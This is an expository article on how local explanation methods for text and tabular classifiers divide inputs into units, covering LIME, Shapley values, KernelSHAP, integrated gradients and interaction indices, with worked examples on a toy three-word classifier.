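# Units of explanation in local explanation methods for text and tabular classifiers

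## What a local explanation is and what its units are

A local explanation is an account of why a classifier gave one prediction. A classifier is a program that learns from labelled examples to sort inputs into a fixed set of classes, such as positive and negative reviews, or loan applicants who are likely and unlikely to repay. Classifiers are often too large for anyone to follow their arithmetic, so researchers have built methods that pick out a few things about an input and present them as what mattered. Those things are the units of explanation. They may be words, phrases, columns of a table, rules, similar cases or small edits, and a person can learn different things from each.

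A text classifier assigns a class to a piece of writing, usually with a probability. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) used 10,662 movie review excerpts, each labeled positive or negative. Before classification, software splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns them into numbers. A simple classifier may use word counts that give rare words more weight, while a neural network turns each token into a long list of numbers that a human reader can't interpret.

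A tabular classifier takes one row of a table as input. The row has a fixed set of columns, each holding a number (such as age) or a category (such as occupation). Hase and Bansal used the Adult dataset, with records of 15,682 people, where the task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Most columns in such a table already mean something to a person.

Local explanations contrast with explanations of the classifier as a whole. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) call interpretability local when it concerns the reasons for a specific decision, such as the rejection of one loan application, and global when it concerns general patterns. They suggest that global interpretability suits scientific work and the search for bias, while local interpretability suits someone who needs a justification for one decision.

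Most of the methods are also post hoc, meaning they explain an already trained classifier without changing it. The alternative is to build a model whose own computation people can follow. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, warn that the claim that a model is "inherently interpretable" still has to be checked.

### A classifier with a known rule

For most classifiers nobody knows the true reasons behind a prediction, which makes explanations hard to check. Lopardo and Garreau (2022), in *Comparing Feature Importance and Rule Extraction for Interpretability on Text Data*, got round this by explaining very simple classifiers whose rules they knew. One of them gives a review the label 1, for positive, if it contains both "not" and "bad", or if it contains "good". Otherwise the label is 0. With z for the review:

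f(z) = 1 if ("not" ∈ z and "bad" ∈ z) or "good" ∈ z, and f(z) = 0 otherwise.

The classification depends only on which of these three words a review contains. The classifier labels five of the eight possible combinations positive: the four with "good", and the one with "not" and "bad" but not "good".

One classifier labels a review positive if it contains the words "not", "bad" and "good", in any order. It therefore gives a positive label to both "The food was not bad, in fact good" and "The food was bad, not good". An explanation of its predictions should reflect that rule, even though the rule is crude.

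### Cutting, selecting and showing

Any explanation involves choosing how to divide the input into units, how to select the units worth reporting, and how to show the result. People often treat these three choices as one.

Doshi-Velez and Kim asked, "What are the basic units of the explanation?" Their candidates were raw features, derived features that mean something to an expert (such as "neurological disorder" for a collection of diseases), and prototypes. They also noted that a prototype can hold far more information than a feature, so the number of units is not a consistent measure of how much an explanation contains.

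*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) illustrates the effect of dividing an input into different units, using one fact-checking example that consists of a claim and its evidence. If the units are single tokens, the important ones could be "Rodney", "California" and "USA". If they are pairs of tokens, "USA" might be paired with "California". If they are pairs of spans (runs of neighbouring tokens treated as one unit), "the most populous county in the USA" might be paired with "Los Angeles County". All three explanations would appear as highlighted text, but only the last makes it easy to see why the two parts of the input belong together.

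Most of the technical work is in selection. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) showed in *Explaining by Removing* that 26 existing methods all remove parts of the input and measure the effect on the model. The methods differ in how they remove a part, which behaviour they measure (such as the probability of a class or the size of the model's error) and how they summarise many removals as a few scores or a short list. These choices are independent, and Covert and colleagues recombined them into more than 60 new methods. Their framework takes the features as given, so it does not determine what should count as a part.

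The same units and fitted model can be displayed in different ways, such as a bar chart of weights or an if-then rule. *LIMEtree* (Sokol and Flach, 2020) fits a small decision tree to a classifier's behaviour around one input. That tree can provide a diagram, importance scores, logical conditions, similar examples, answers to what-if questions, or the changes that would alter the prediction.

LIME, a well-known tool that fits a simple weighted model around one input, can hide the fact that a local explanation is built from separate parts. Sokol, Santos-Rodriguez and colleagues (2019), in *bLIMEy*, objected that people treat LIME as the whole of its class of methods. They split it into a representation of the input, a way of sampling variations and a final model, each of which a user can replace. The parts still have to fit together. For example, a linear model adds up one weight per unit,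 and its weights can mislead when the units depend on each other, as neighbouring words do.

### The interpretable representation

The units of an input must be encoded in a form that a computer can work with. Sokol and Flach (2024), in *Interpretable representations in explainable AI*, use the term "interpretable representation" for the translation of an input into concepts that people understand. It is most commonly a vector with a 1 for each concept that is present and a 0 for each that is absent.

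Text is easy to translate to and from a binary vector with one entry per distinct word. The review "The food was not bad, in fact good" has eight distinct words, so it becomes (1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1). Changing the fourth entry to 0 removes "not" and gives (1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1), which stands for "The food was bad, in fact good." A method can run the classifier on the texts for all 2⁸ = 256 such vectors, or for a sample of them, and record how the output changes.

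Sokol and Flach allow a component to be a word stem or a group of words, even non-adjacent ones, as well as a single word. If "not bad" is one component, the vector has seven entries and no setting of them separates "not" from "bad", so nothing computed from it can be used to measure the effect of either word alone.

Tables take more work. Sokol and Flach's example is a food product with 70 g of sugar per 100 g. One could write 1 for any product with exactly 70 g and 0 for all the rest. That suits categories, but with numbers it lumps 69 g together with 0 g and 100 g as "absent", and people think in terms such as "high sugar content" anyway. The usual remedy is discretisation, which means cutting the column into intervals: below 40, from 40 up to 80, and 80 or more. For a row x and the explained row x̊, the entry for column i is then

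x⋆ᵢ = 1 if xᵢ and x̊ᵢ lie in the same interval or have the same category, and x⋆ᵢ = 0 otherwise.

The explained row is again all ones. A product with 45 g of sugar gets a 1 in this column, while products with 10 g and 95 g both get a 0 and so become indistinguishable. The result also depends on where the cuts fall, and Sokol and Flach criticize how they are commonly placed.

### Deleting a word, replacing a column

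In a text, switching a 1 to a 0 can mean deleting a word. If "not" is removed, the classifier can process the shorter text like any other. Sokol and Flach point out that this depends more on text classifiers accepting inputs of varying length than on the representation.

Some methods replace removed words with a placeholder. *A Sea of Words* (Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau, 2022) analyses a rule-finding method that replaces each removed word with a fixed token from outside the dictionary. Hase and Bansal, for one of their methods, set the numbers that represent the token to zero. Deleting words can also cause problems. Sun notes that such interventions may remove useful context or produce inputs unlike the ones the classifier normally gets. For example, few reviewers would write "The food was, in fact good".

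Most tabular classifiers need a value in every column, so a column cannot be left out. Setting it to zero does not remove its information either, because zero is also a value, which in an age column describes a newborn. Hase and Bansal write that in a table "variables can never take on meaningless values". To remove a column's information, one has to replace its value with another, and the measured effect then depends on which value is used.

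Suppose a classifier gives a 45-year-old a probability of 0.8 of earning over $50,000. With the other columns unchanged, it gives 0.3 at age 20, 0.7 at 35 and 0.8 at 60. For the same classifier and person, age 45 seems to add 0.5 to the probability if we replace it with 20, but 0.2 if we replace it with each of the three other ages and average the resulting probabilities (0.6).

Covert and colleagues found three broad solutions in use. Some methods insert a neutral or default value, some average the output over a distribution of values, and others train a separate model for every subset of the columns, which means 1,024 models for ten columns. Averaging requires choosing where the values come from. Drawing ages from the whole table, regardless of the other columns, can pair an age of 17 with a doctorate. Hase and Bansal avoided this by estimating the distribution of the missing column from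 the remaining ones. Covert and colleagues argue for the same approach, on the grounds that it is the only way to average out a column that agrees with the standard axioms of probability.

Intervals add randomness to the procedure. Sokol and Flach (2020) explain in *Towards Faithful and Meaningful Interpretable Representations* that a 0 for a numerical column means only that the value lies outside the explained row's interval. To build a row the classifier can process, the software picks another interval at random and then draws a number from within it. The same vector can therefore produce different rows on different runs, whereas a text vector always produces the same words. In *bLIMEy*, Sokol and colleagues identified this step as a source of the randomness that others had noticed in LIME's explanations but had not traced. Sampling complete rows first and then translating them into ones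 and zeros avoids this step. The sampling must then stay close to the explained row, because the vector no longer ensures this.

So a weight on a word and a weight on a column measure different things, even when they appear in identical bar charts. The word's weight describes the effect of removing the word from the review, while the age column's weight describes the effect of giving the same person a different age. The age weight means little unless the reader knows how the method chose that other age.

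### The five families of unit

Methods for text and tables draw on five families of unit.

- Single words or columns, each with an attribution, which is a number for how much that unit pushed the prediction up or down.
- Phrases, interactions and groups of columns, which assign a number to several things acting together.
- If-then rules, among them anchors: conditions that, when they hold, keep the prediction the same with high probability.
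- Similar cases and prototypes, which are representative examples, or parts of examples, that the input resembles.
- Counterfactual explanations, each a small change to the input that would change the prediction.

### Faithfulness, plausibility and simulatability

Much disagreement over units comes from people judging explanations by different standards. Jacovi and Goldberg define faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process, and plausibility as how convincing the explanation is to people. An explanation can have either quality without the other. They describe a text generator trained on human-written explanations to justify each of a model's decisions. Its output will sound right but need not reflect how the model made the decision. They imagine a judge who sees such an explanation beside a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, and takes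 it for the model's actual reasoning. In that case, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst possible outcome.

Researchers often measure plausibility by comparing the words a method highlights with a rationale, the words that people marked as the reason for the label. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) describes this practice and the more direct one of asking people what they think. Neither can establish faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that if people could tell by looking whether an explanation matched the model, they would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Faithfulness therefore has to be tested on the model itself, and these tests are proxies because the model's reasoning can't be observed directly. Jacovi and Goldberg also want researchers to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, since any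 explanation simplifies and a determined critic will always find some input on which it fails.

Hase and Bansal call a model simulatable when a person can predict its behaviour on new inputs. The forward test uses fresh inputs. In the counterfactual test, people see an input, the model's output and an explanation, and then predict the output for an edited copy of that input. For example, someone who had understood the three-word classifier from its output on "The food was not bad, in fact good" would know that it also labels "The food was bad, not good" positive.

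Both versions go back to Doshi-Velez and Kim, though they asked people to say what edit would change the output. Hase and Bansal supplied the edits themselves, which makes the test easier to run on many people. They also measured how well people predicted before seeing any explanation, because some outputs are easy to guess. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) uses the same control in a test for question-answering models. The predictor guesses once without the explanation and once with it, and any improvement counts in the explanation's favour.

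An explanation that helps people is not necessarily faithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a hypothetical system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the nicer-looking highlights and would make better decisions with the system than without it, even though the highlights would have nothing to do with how the model reached its answers.

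## The case for single words and columns with weights

The simplest explanation gives each word or column its own attribution. *From XAI to Stories* (2026) describes LIME and SHAP as the two most widely adopted post hoc methods, and both produce explanations of this kind.

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced LIME in *Why Should I Trust You?* and made much of the original case for explaining predictions with weighted words and columns. In their opening example, a classifier predicts that a patient has the flu. The explanation lists sneezing and headache as evidence for flu and "no fatigue" as evidence against it. A doctor can check this list against what she knows about flu without knowing anything about the classifier.

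The approach works on any classifier, because it only requires running the classifier on altered inputs. The units don't have to be the classifier's own inputs. For example, Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME to explain the predictions of a forest of 1,000 decision trees in terms of the words in each review, although the forest received each review as one list of numbers, averaged over its words.

The sign and size of each weight let a reader estimate how a prediction would change if some words were removed. In a simulation, Ribeiro and colleagues marked a random quarter of the words as untrustworthy and tested whether each prediction would stay the same without them. A simulated user with LIME's weights could subtract the untrustworthy words and see whether the total still supported the prediction. With only a list of important words, the user had to reject every prediction whose list contained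 an untrustworthy word. LIME's weights led to better judgments for all four types of classifier on both sets of reviews.

Scoring all the words can also reveal a problem nobody was looking for. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it got 94% of held-out posts right. The explanations gave heavy weight to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The same classifier got only 57.3% right on web pages about the two subjects.

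### How LIME explains a text

LIME stands for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. It looks for a simple model g that imitates the classifier f near the input x:

ξ(x) = argmin over g of L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g)

L measures how badly g imitates f, πₓ makes errors close to x count for more, and Ω penalises complicated explanations. For text, g is a linear model with one coefficient per distinct word. Mardaoui and Garreau (2021), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, describe what the public software does by default:

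1. List the d distinct words of the text.
2. Make 5,000 altered copies. For each copy, draw a number s between 1 and d, choose s words at random and delete every occurrence of them.
3. Run the classifier on each copy and record the probability of the class in question.
4. Give each copy the weight exp(−(1 − √(1 − s/d))² / 2ν²), where the bandwidth ν is 0.25. The weight shrinks as more words disappear.
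5. Fit a linear model that predicts the recorded probabilities from which words are present, with errors on heavily weighted copies counting for more.

For a review with eight distinct words, a copy missing one word gets a weight of 0.97, a copy missing four gets 0.50, and a copy missing seven gets 0.04. The coefficients of the linear model are the attributions, and the user sees the largest ones. Ribeiro and colleagues kept the list short by first selecting a fixed number of words, usually ten, and then fitting coefficients for only those words.

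"Why Should I Trust You?" tests LIME on logistic regressions and decision trees trained to use at most ten words on any review. Because those words were known, the experiment could measure how many of them each explanation method recovered. LIME found more than 90% on average. A greedy method that removed one word at a time did much worse on the decision trees, because removing a single word often didn't change the prediction.

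### The three-word classifier by hand

The running example, which checks for "good" or for both "not" and "bad", has the same problem. Deleting any one word from "The food was not bad, in fact good" leaves the label at 1, so a method that only tries single deletions would give every word a score of zero. *Dimensions of Power* (Naudot, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) points out this weakness of leave-one-out scores in general.

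Trying combinations of deletions solves this problem. Only three words matter to this classifier, so there are eight patterns of kept and deleted words to check. The table shows the label for each pattern and the totals from two sets of attributions. The Shapley totals come from a method explained later.

| Words kept | Label | Total from linear fit | Total from Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|
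| none | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| not | 0 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| bad | 0 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| not, bad | 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| good | 1 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| not, good | 1 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| bad, good | 1 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| not, bad, good | 1 | 1.25 | 1.00 |

If all eight patterns count equally, each coefficient of the linear fit is the average label with the word minus the average label without it. With "good" the label is always 1, and without it the average is 1/4, so the coefficient of "good" is 0.75. With "not" the average is 3/4, and without it 2/4, so its coefficient is 0.25. "Bad" has the same averages as "not", so its coefficient is also 0.25. The intercept, the fitted value when no words are left, is 0.

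The three attributions add up to 1.25, which is 0.25 higher than the classifier's output for the full review. A least-squares fit spreads its errors over all the patterns and may not be exact for any of them, including the review it is meant to explain. For the pattern with "not" and "bad" but without "good", the fit is 0.5 too low.

Real LIME would give somewhat different numbers, because it samples the deletions and weights the copies by closeness. It first draws the number of words to delete, so some copies lose nearly every word and others lose very few. As a result, the presence of one word is correlated with the presence of the rest. For the eight-word review, with unlimited copies and no closeness weights, this sampling gives 0.71 for "good", 0.21 each for "not" and "bad", and 0.01 for each of the five irrelevant words. The closeness weights change these values, and a finite sample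 adds noise. Lopardo and Garreau ran the default software 100 times on a review with this classifier. On average, "not" and "bad" received equal positive weights, "good" received a higher one, and the other words received almost none.

### What Mardaoui and Garreau proved

This agreement has a mathematical explanation. Mardaoui and Garreau proved that text LIME's coefficients converge to fixed values as the number of perturbed copies of the text grows, and derived a formula for those values. The formula let them check whether LIME gives sensible explanations for classifiers simple enough to understand without it.

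For a classifier that only checks whether one word is present, the formula gives that word a weight of 1 and every other word 0. For a rule that requires several words together, the words in the rule all get the same large weight, and the other words get weights that shrink towards zero as the text gets longer. The weight of each word in the rule falls as the rule gets longer. With a very wide bandwidth, each word of a two-word rule is weighted 0.5 above the irrelevant words, and each word of a three-word rule 0.3 above them.

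Mardaoui and Garreau also studied linear models that use TF-IDF scores, which are word counts that give rare words more weight. Here LIME's weight for a word is approximately

1.36 × (the word's coefficient in the model) × (the word's TF-IDF score in the document).

The ranking of words matches their actual contributions to the model's output, up to a constant factor. The derivation assumes a wide bandwidth, but experiments with the default bandwidth agreed closely with it.

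The formula is also linear in the classifier, so the explanation of a sum of two models is the sum of their explanations. Because a random forest averages many trees, these results for simple rules also apply to a forest whose trees test for the presence of words. They apply less directly to a neural network that reads words in order.

The same analysis showed that the choice of bandwidth can matter a great deal, and Mardaoui and Garreau knew of no principled way to make it. In one review, the word "came" had a negative weight at a bandwidth of about 0.1 and a positive one above 0.2. This is a serious problem for words with small weights, because the sign is supposed to be the most dependable part of an attribution.

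### How LIME explains a row of a table

Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, analysed LIME's default procedure for numerical columns. The software divides each column into four intervals, each holding a quarter of the training data, and records the mean and standard deviation within each interval. To make an altered row, it picks one interval at random for each column and draws a value from a normal distribution with that interval's mean and standard deviation, cut off at the interval's edges.

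The software codes each column as present or absent and then, as it does for text, fits a linear model to the classifier's outputs. The result is a weight for a range, such as "age between 37 and 48: +0.12".

When all the altered rows count equally, Garreau and von Luxburg's formula for this weight reduces to the classifier's average output when the column stays in its original interval, minus its average output when the column falls in one of the other three. They also proved that a column the classifier ignores gets a weight of zero, apart from sampling noise.

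Tabular LIME's default closeness weights are fairly similar to one another. An altered row that differs from the original in k of its d columns gets the weight exp(−k / (1.5d)). Even a row that falls in a different interval in every column gets 0.51, whereas a text with all its words removed gets less than 0.001. Tabular LIME is therefore much less local than its name suggests, and the weight it gives age describes the effect of age across much of the table.

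Garreau and von Luxburg also stress that the software draws each column independently. Users can switch the intervals off, but this changes what the weights mean. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (Patel, 2026) used LIME without intervals on the Adult data, so each weight is a slope that gives the change in the fitted output per standard deviation of the column.

### Shapley values

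LIME's weights need not add up to anything in particular. Shapley values do, and that is much of their appeal. They come from cooperative game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed them in 1953 as a way to divide the proceeds of joint work among the players. In an explanation the players are the words or columns, and the value v(S) of a group S is the classifier's output when only the members of S are present. The Shapley value of player i among the M players in N is

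φᵢ = Σ over S ⊆ N∖{i} of [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ].

The first bracket is the share of all orderings of the players in which exactly the members of the group S come before i. The second is the change in output when i joins S. So one can also calculate a word's Shapley value by adding the words one at a time, in every possible order, and averaging how much the output changes when that word is added.

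Three words can arrive in six orders. In the running example exactly one arrival in each order changes the label from 0 to 1:

- "not", "bad", "good": the label changes when "bad" arrives.
- "bad", "not", "good": it changes when "not" arrives.
- In the other four orders it changes when "good" arrives.

The Shapley values are therefore 4/6 = 2/3 for "good" and 1/6 each for "not" and "bad". They must sum to 1 because every order starts from the empty text with label 0 and ends at the full review with label 1.

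The linear fit and the Shapley values differ only in how they average a word's effects. The effect of adding "good" is 0 if the text already has both "not" and "bad", and 1 otherwise. The linear fit weights the four combinations of "not" and "bad" equally, which gives 3/4. Shapley's formula gives a weight of 1/3 to each case where the text has neither word or both, and 1/6 to each case where it has only one, which gives 2/3. The word "not" has an effect only when "bad" is present and "good" is absent. That case has a weight of 1/4 in the linear fit and 1/6 in the Shapley value.

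Game theorists call the equal weighting the Banzhaf value. *Kernel Banzhaf* (2024) proves that a linear regression over all subsets gives exactly these values, so the figures of 0.75, 0.25 and 0.25 follow from a general result. Naudot and colleagues compare the Banzhaf and Shapley values on four classical requirements. Both give identical scores to players with identical effects, give zero to a player that never has an effect, and don't depend on how the players are labelled. Only the Shapley value guarantees that the scores sum to the value of the full group.

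How much the sum matters depends on the use. Accounting for a predicted probability of 0.8 requires parts that add up to it, but either index will do for finding which words mattered most, since both give the same ranking here.

### KernelSHAP and its background rows

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, combined the two approaches under the name SHAP. They showed that, among methods that explain a prediction as a sum of one number per unit, only the Shapley values satisfy all three of the following properties. The numbers must add up to the prediction (local accuracy). A unit missing from the input must get zero (missingness). If the classifier changes so that a unit's effect grows or stays the same whatever other units are present, that unit's number must not fall (consistency).

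Exact Shapley values require the classifier's output for every subset, which is 4,096 subsets for twelve columns and over a billion for thirty. Lundberg and Lee showed that a weighted linear regression like LIME's also yields Shapley values, provided a subset with |z| units present gets the weight

π(z) = (M − 1) / [ C(M, |z|) × |z| × (M − |z|) ],

where C(M, |z|) is the number of subsets of that size. KernelSHAP fits this regression to a sample of the subsets. With twelve columns, a subset that keeps one column, or all but one, weighs 252 times as much as a subset that keeps six. LIME's weights, by contrast, favour only the copies close to the original.

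The formula gives the empty and full subsets infinite weight. *Improving KernelSHAP* (2020) writes this as two constraints, that the fit must match the classifier exactly when nothing is present and when everything is. With three words, the six remaining patterns each get a weight of 1/3, so in the running example the constraints alone change 0.75, 0.25 and 0.25 to 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6.

In a table, KernelSHAP fills the absent columns from background rows, usually a sample of the training data. To find the value of {age, occupation} for one person, it keeps her age and occupation, copies the other columns from a background row, and runs the classifier. It does this for every background row and averages the outputs. The attributions then satisfy

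Σ φᵢ = f(x) − (average output over the background rows).

The background determines what the explanation accounts for. Suppose the classifier gives a woman a probability of 0.8 of earning over $50,000. If the background is a cross-section of the population with an average output of 0.24, her attributions add up to 0.56 and explain why she scores above the population average. If the background consists of her colleagues and they also average 0.8, her attributions add up to zero. Both explanations are correct, but readers can't tell which comparison a bar chart shows if it omits the background.

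Patel's study of the Adult data used 40 background rows and 1,500 subsets of twelve columns, or up to 60,000 altered rows per explanation, and each explanation took about 2.5 seconds. Patel used real rows for the background instead of averages because the software stored occupations as whole numbers, and the average of two codes may not correspond to any occupation. When Patel repeated the explanations with different random seeds, LIME's were 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent than KernelSHAP's, though the two methods did not use equal amounts of computation.

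The uniqueness proof holds only for a given value function v. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP values by drawing values for the absent columns conditional on the present ones, but KernelSHAP treats the columns as independent. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, note that the two definitions generally give different Shapley values when the columns are related. They conclude that every attribution method makes assumptions and that authors should report theirs. They also cite Krishna and colleagues' comparison of six attribution methods, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

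### Gradients

Explaining a neural network takes less computation with the gradient, which measures how fast the output changes with a small change in each input number. Standard software computes it for all the inputs at once. But the gradient can mislead when used alone. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, even though x is the only reason the output is 1.

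Their remedy, integrated gradients, adds up the gradients along a straight line from a neutral baseline x′ to the input x:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dα.

For text, the baseline usually replaces each token's embedding with a vector of zeros. The attributions sum to F(x) − F(x′). Usually, 20 to 300 gradient calculations are enough to approximate them. Sundararajan and colleagues applied the method to a network that predicts what type of answer a question calls for. They found that the network relied on sensible cues, such as "how many" for a number, but also wrongly treated "charles" as a sign of a yes/no question.

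Integrated gradients and Shapley values can disagree about the same function. If the output is the smaller of x₁ and x₂, the baseline is (0, 0) and the input is (1, 3), integrated gradients assign the whole output to x₁, while Shapley values assign half to each variable. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between these answers somewhat subjective, but they argued that integrated gradients was the only method of its kind to treat symmetric variables alike. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that others later found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and gives four sets of conditions that do single out integrated gradients.

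*Aumann-SHAP* (2026) criticizes how Shapley values divide credit between interacting inputs. Its test function is x₁x₂² + x₃, with every input moving from 0 to 1. The product x₁x₂² contributes 1, which Shapley values split equally between x₁ and x₂. Measuring each input's contribution as they all rise gradually together gives x₁ a third and x₂ two thirds, because x₂ is squared. The paper calls the equal split a permanent bias. That criticism seems fair for a column like income, which can rise gradually, but it has less force for words. A review can't contain half of "not", so an equal split between "not" and "bad" is the natural one.

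### What single weights hide

The main objection to all these methods is that one number per word can't show how words combine. Suppose a review contains "not" and "bad", and consider three classifiers. The first outputs 1 only if both words are present, the second outputs 1 if either is present, and the third adds 1/2 for each word present. For all three, each word has a Shapley value of 1/2 and a coefficient of 1/2 in an equally weighted linear fit. The linear fits differ only in their intercepts, which the usual bar chart leaves out.

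The loss matters when people use the weights to predict what an edit would do. In the running example, "good" has a Shapley value of 2/3, and the other two words have 1/3 between them. The review stays positive without "good", because "not" and "bad" together are enough, but a reader going by the weights would expect it to turn negative.

An example that Lundberg and Lee used in favour of Shapley values shows the same thing. A sickness score is 5 if a patient has only a fever or only a cough, 2 if the patient has both, and 0 otherwise. They asked people to divide a score of 2 between the two symptoms, and the answers agreed more closely with SHAP, which gives 1 to each, than with the other methods. This is a reasonable division of credit, but someone who read the two 1s as effects would expect the score to drop to 1 if the cough went away, when it would rise to 5.

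The researchers who developed these methods concede much of this. Sundararajan and colleagues write that they had not addressed interactions between inputs or the logic the network uses. Ribeiro and colleagues accept that there may be no faithful linear explanation where the classifier is highly non-linear even close to the input. They suggest measuring how well the linear model fits the altered copies and showing that figure to the user. For the three-word classifier, the equally weighted fit accounts for 73% of the variation in the labels over the eight patterns. A reader could tell from that figure that the explanation leaves something out, but not what it leaves out.

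The best defence of single weights is that there are far fewer of them than there are combinations of words. A review with 35 distinct words has 35 weights, of which perhaps six are worth showing, but it has 595 pairs of words and 6,545 triples. Most of those combinations will have no effect, and someone has to decide which ones to score. Single weights at least show which words took part. In the running example, they pick out exactly the three words in the rule, with the right signs, but do not show how the rule combines them.

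## The case for phrases, interactions and feature groups

A reader who sees positive weights on "not" and "bad" has to guess that the words affect the prediction only in combination. Larger units show the combination explicitly, either as a number for a pair of words or as one number for a whole phrase, sentence or set of columns.

The usual argument for larger units is that words often carry meaning together. Boyle, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *CafGa*, use a sentence about an arduous journey whose view at the top "made it worth it". Those four words turn the sentence positive, but separate weights on "made" and "it" mean little to a reader. Boyle and colleagues also object that word-level scores are slow to compute for long texts, because more parts generally require more runs of the model.

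### A number for a pair of words

The Shapley interaction index extends the Shapley value from one player to two. *TN-SHAP-G* (2026) gives the formula. It starts from the effect of adding words i and j together, minus the effects of adding each alone, when the words in S are already present:

Δᵢⱼ(S) = v(S ∪ {i, j}) − v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S ∪ {j}) + v(S)

The index is a weighted average of this quantity over every set S that contains neither word, where n is the number of players:

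φᵢⱼ = Σ over S ⊆ N∖{i, j} of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 2)! / (n − 1)! ] × Δᵢⱼ(S)

Only three words matter in the running example, so each pair leaves one other word, which is either absent or present. Each case has a weight of 1/2.

| Pair | Third word absent | Third word present | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| not, bad | 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1 | 1 − 1 − 1 + 1 = 0 | +1/2 |
| not, good | 1 − 0 − 1 + 0 = 0 | 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1 | −1/2 |
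| bad, good | 1 − 0 − 1 + 0 = 0 | 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1 | −1/2 |

A positive index means that the two words complement each other, as "not" and "bad" do when neither is enough alone. A negative index means that they are partly redundant, as when "not" adds nothing once "good" is in the review. *On the Extension of Pseudo-Boolean Functions for the Aggregation of Interacting Criteria* (2008) draws the same distinction for decisions with two criteria, which are complementary if an option must satisfy both and substitutive if one is enough.

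The index also distinguishes the three classifiers that have the same single-word weights. The pair scores +1 if the classifier needs both words, −1 if either word is enough, and 0 if each word adds 1/2.

An interaction value is still an average. The +1/2 for "not" and "bad" averages a joint effect of 1 without "good" and 0 with it, and the review being explained contains "good". Likewise, as *Shapley Value Approximation Based on k-Additive Games* (2025) notes, an index of zero means only that there is no interaction on average.

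The values also do not add up to the prediction, a drawback that *Faith-Shap* (2022) calls critical. In the running example, the three Shapley values and three pair values sum to 1/2, while the classifier's output is 1.

### Scoring a group as one player

A method can avoid scoring every pair by defining groups first and then scoring each group as if it were a single word. The simplest groups are fixed units of text. *INTERPRETO* (Poché, Mullor and colleagues, 2025) describes a software library that lets users choose tokens, words or sentences for any of its ten attribution methods. The library uses words by default because parts of words and the special tokens that models add to a text can be hard to interpret.

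PartitionSHAP, the default method for text in the SHAP software, arranges features in a tree of nested groups. According to SHAP's documentation, it computes Owen values, which are Shapley values applied recursively to the tree. This means averaging only over the orders in which the members of a group arrive together. If "not" and "bad" form a group, four of the six orders remain. The label changes at "good" in two of them, at "not" in one and at "bad" in one. "Good" therefore gets 1/2 and the others 1/4 each, instead of their ordinary Shapley values of 2/3 and 1/6.

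With a balanced tree, the number of model runs grows with the square of the number of words instead of doubling with every extra word. If the software reaches its limit on model runs before splitting every group, it leaves the remaining credit with whole groups. SHAP's *Partition explainer* describes this as suitable for stretches of text but possibly undesirable for tables, where a user may want to know which of two related columns mattered.

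Even with the same classifier and review, a poor tree can give zero credit to one of the three words in the classifier's rule. Suppose the first split divides the review into "The food was not" and "bad, in fact good". "Not" is then added either before both "bad" and "good" or after both, so it never changes the label. Its Owen value is zero, while "bad" gets 1/4 and "good" gets 3/4.

### Columns that come from one category

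In tables, the strongest case for grouping is for categorical columns. Many classifiers accept only numbers, so software replaces a column such as occupation with one yes/no column per occupation. A teacher then has a 1 under "teacher" and a 0 under "nurse", "manager" and the rest. If a method scores these columns separately, its bar chart may have one bar for being a teacher and another for not being a manager, although changing occupation always changes two columns. A method that fills in columns independently will also run the classifier on people with two occupations or none.

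A common remedy is to add up the Shapley values of the yes/no columns. Amoukou, Salaün and Brunel (2021), in *Accurate Shapley Values for explaining tree-based models*, show that this is generally wrong, because splitting a column adds players to the game, which changes how the credit is shared. Likewise, in the three-word classifier, the Shapley values of "not" and "bad" add up to 1/3, but the two words get 1/2 if they count as one player. The value of "good" also changes, from 2/3 to 1/2, so the error affects columns outside the group too.

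Amoukou and colleagues proved that treating the yes/no columns as one player gives exactly the Shapley value of the original category and leaves the other columns with the values they would have had without the encoding. In a simulation with one category and three numerical columns, summing the separate values of the yes/no columns often gave the wrong sign. The sign also depended on whether the software had created a column for every level of the category or left out the redundant last one. *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (2023) also calls summing these values a common misconception and recommends Owen values instead.

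The same reasoning applies to a numerical column that software has split into intervals. Amoukou and colleagues represented each such column with ten yes/no columns and scored the ten together. These groups are easier to defend than phrases in a text because the yes/no columns came from a single original column.

### Starting large and splitting

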